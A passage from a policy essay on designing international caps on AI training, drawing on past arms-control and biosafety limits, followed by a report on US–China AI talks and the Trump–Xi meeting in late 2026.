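Past limits suggest that a designated body should be able to change the cap without renegotiating the whole agreement. NIH could amend its recombinant DNA rules but had no clear procedure for doing so, and the delay kept harmless work under strict controls. American officials could easily revise the computer thresholds, but their revisions mostly followed the market. An AI agency should have to justify each change by explaining what models at the new level could do. GAO found that kind of justification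 missing for the computer thresholds.

The agreement also has to settle what happens to the cap if the parties cannot agree on a change. In 1936 the limit on guns went back to 16 inches when Japan refused 14, and Iran's limits had expiry dates. A fixed AI cap would become looser in effect as methods improved, so the safer default is an automatic yearly reduction unless the parties decide otherwise. None of the earlier limits described here worked that way, although Lodal and Sonnenfeldt warned in 1974 that a high nuclear threshold would look ridiculous without a promise to lower it.

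Pachocki wants developers to agree in advance on what they must achieve before going beyond each limit. That would avoid some of the confusion that arose over when to relax the recombinant DNA rules. But the companies that want to go further should not decide whether they have met the condition. The 2017 review of gain-of-function research failed partly because the agency that funded a project also chose whether outsiders saw it.

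The 1936 escalator clause is a good model for responding when an outsider exceeds the cap, because it made the parties consult for three months before any of them could act alone. The training run described above also takes 90 days, so an AI version would need a shorter deadline.

A government that leaves an AI cap agreement could start a large training run the day its obligations end. A notice period like the two years in the 1922 treaty would give others time to prepare. Under the Iran deal, inspectors were to keep monitoring centrifuge parts for years after the limit on centrifuges expired. Inspectors of AI chips could likewise stay after a cap ended.

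The nuclear testers' "whoops" clause would matter most for a cap on how well a model performs in tests. A developer can count operations before training starts but can't know exactly what the model will be able to do. Without an allowance for mistakes, an honest developer that slightly exceeded the cap would have a reason to hide it. The allowance should excuse the mistake but require the developer to stop and report it. The parties should also avoid a long delay before the cap takes effect, because both sides used the delay before the nuclear limit to carry out large tests.

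### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments held their first AI dialogue within their trade negotiations in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), citing both governments' statements, reports that they agreed later that month to hold another exchange in or by November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Before the November meeting, US Treasury Secretary Bessent said the talks were also meant for sharing good practices for testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

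Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). In his speech at the Asia-Pacific summit there, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The next day Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must be involved in any major military operation that uses AI. VOA notes that no written statement after the talks included the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

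Trump then announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details or dates, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). None of the announced results limits how capable a model may be. They are closer to Daley's exchange of warnings, which covers incidents but not planned training runs, than to a cap.

China has been more willing to talk about international rules. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Dodge and Hochberg see as an attempt to write the rules in China's favor. China also objected to the new American limits on chips and remote computing, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a report in Chinese state media. Bessent said the agreement on military AI would not change the competition between the two countries,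 and that American laboratories had to keep their lead. The presidents expect to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
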